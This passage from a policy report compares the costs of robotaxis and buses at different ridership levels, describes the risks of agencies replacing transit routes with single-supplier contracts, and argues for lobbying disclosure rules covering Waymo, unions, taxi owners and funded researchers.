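With six passengers an hour, robotaxis would cost $90, which is $60 less than the bus. With 30 passengers an hour, they would cost $450, three times as much as the bus. Real prices vary widely, but the comparison shows why replacing a bus with robotaxis is plausible late at night or in thinly populated suburbs and a bad idea on a busy street.

MIT News quoted Zipper as warning that the industry's embrace of public transportation "conceals a wolf in sheep's clothing." An agency that closes a route in favor of robotaxis may lose the drivers and political support needed to restore it, and the company could then raise its price. People who use wheelchairs could also be worse off if a robotaxi service did not have to meet the accessibility rules that apply to public transit.

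Short contracts, competing suppliers and a public fare would reduce these risks. National City Lines' ten-year supply contracts are a warning because they prevented local transit companies from buying from anyone else. Smith and Wansley propose banning contracts that lock riders or partners into one network and letting people book competing services in one place. When they wrote, people in Austin and Atlanta could hail a Waymo only through Uber's app. If an agency can't find at least two willing suppliers, keeping the bus may be worth the extra cost.

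### Lobbying disclosure

Requiring companies to report their lobbying costs little and excludes no one from the debate. San Francisco's records showed that Waymo had far more contacts with officials than its spending suggested. Waymo also joined Toronto's lobbyist registry in December 2025, before it had a service there, according to Norton. Disclosure rules should also cover unions and taxi owners.

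Ordinary lobbying reports leave out some important kinds of influence. They would not have listed the anonymous donors behind Nashville's transit opponents, or Studebaker's funding of a Harvard traffic bureau whose engineers advised cities. Disclosure would be more useful if researchers and campaign groups also had to name their main funders whenever they testified. Officials could then consider who had paid for the evidence when judging it, although the records still could not show what the officials would have decided without the lobbying.
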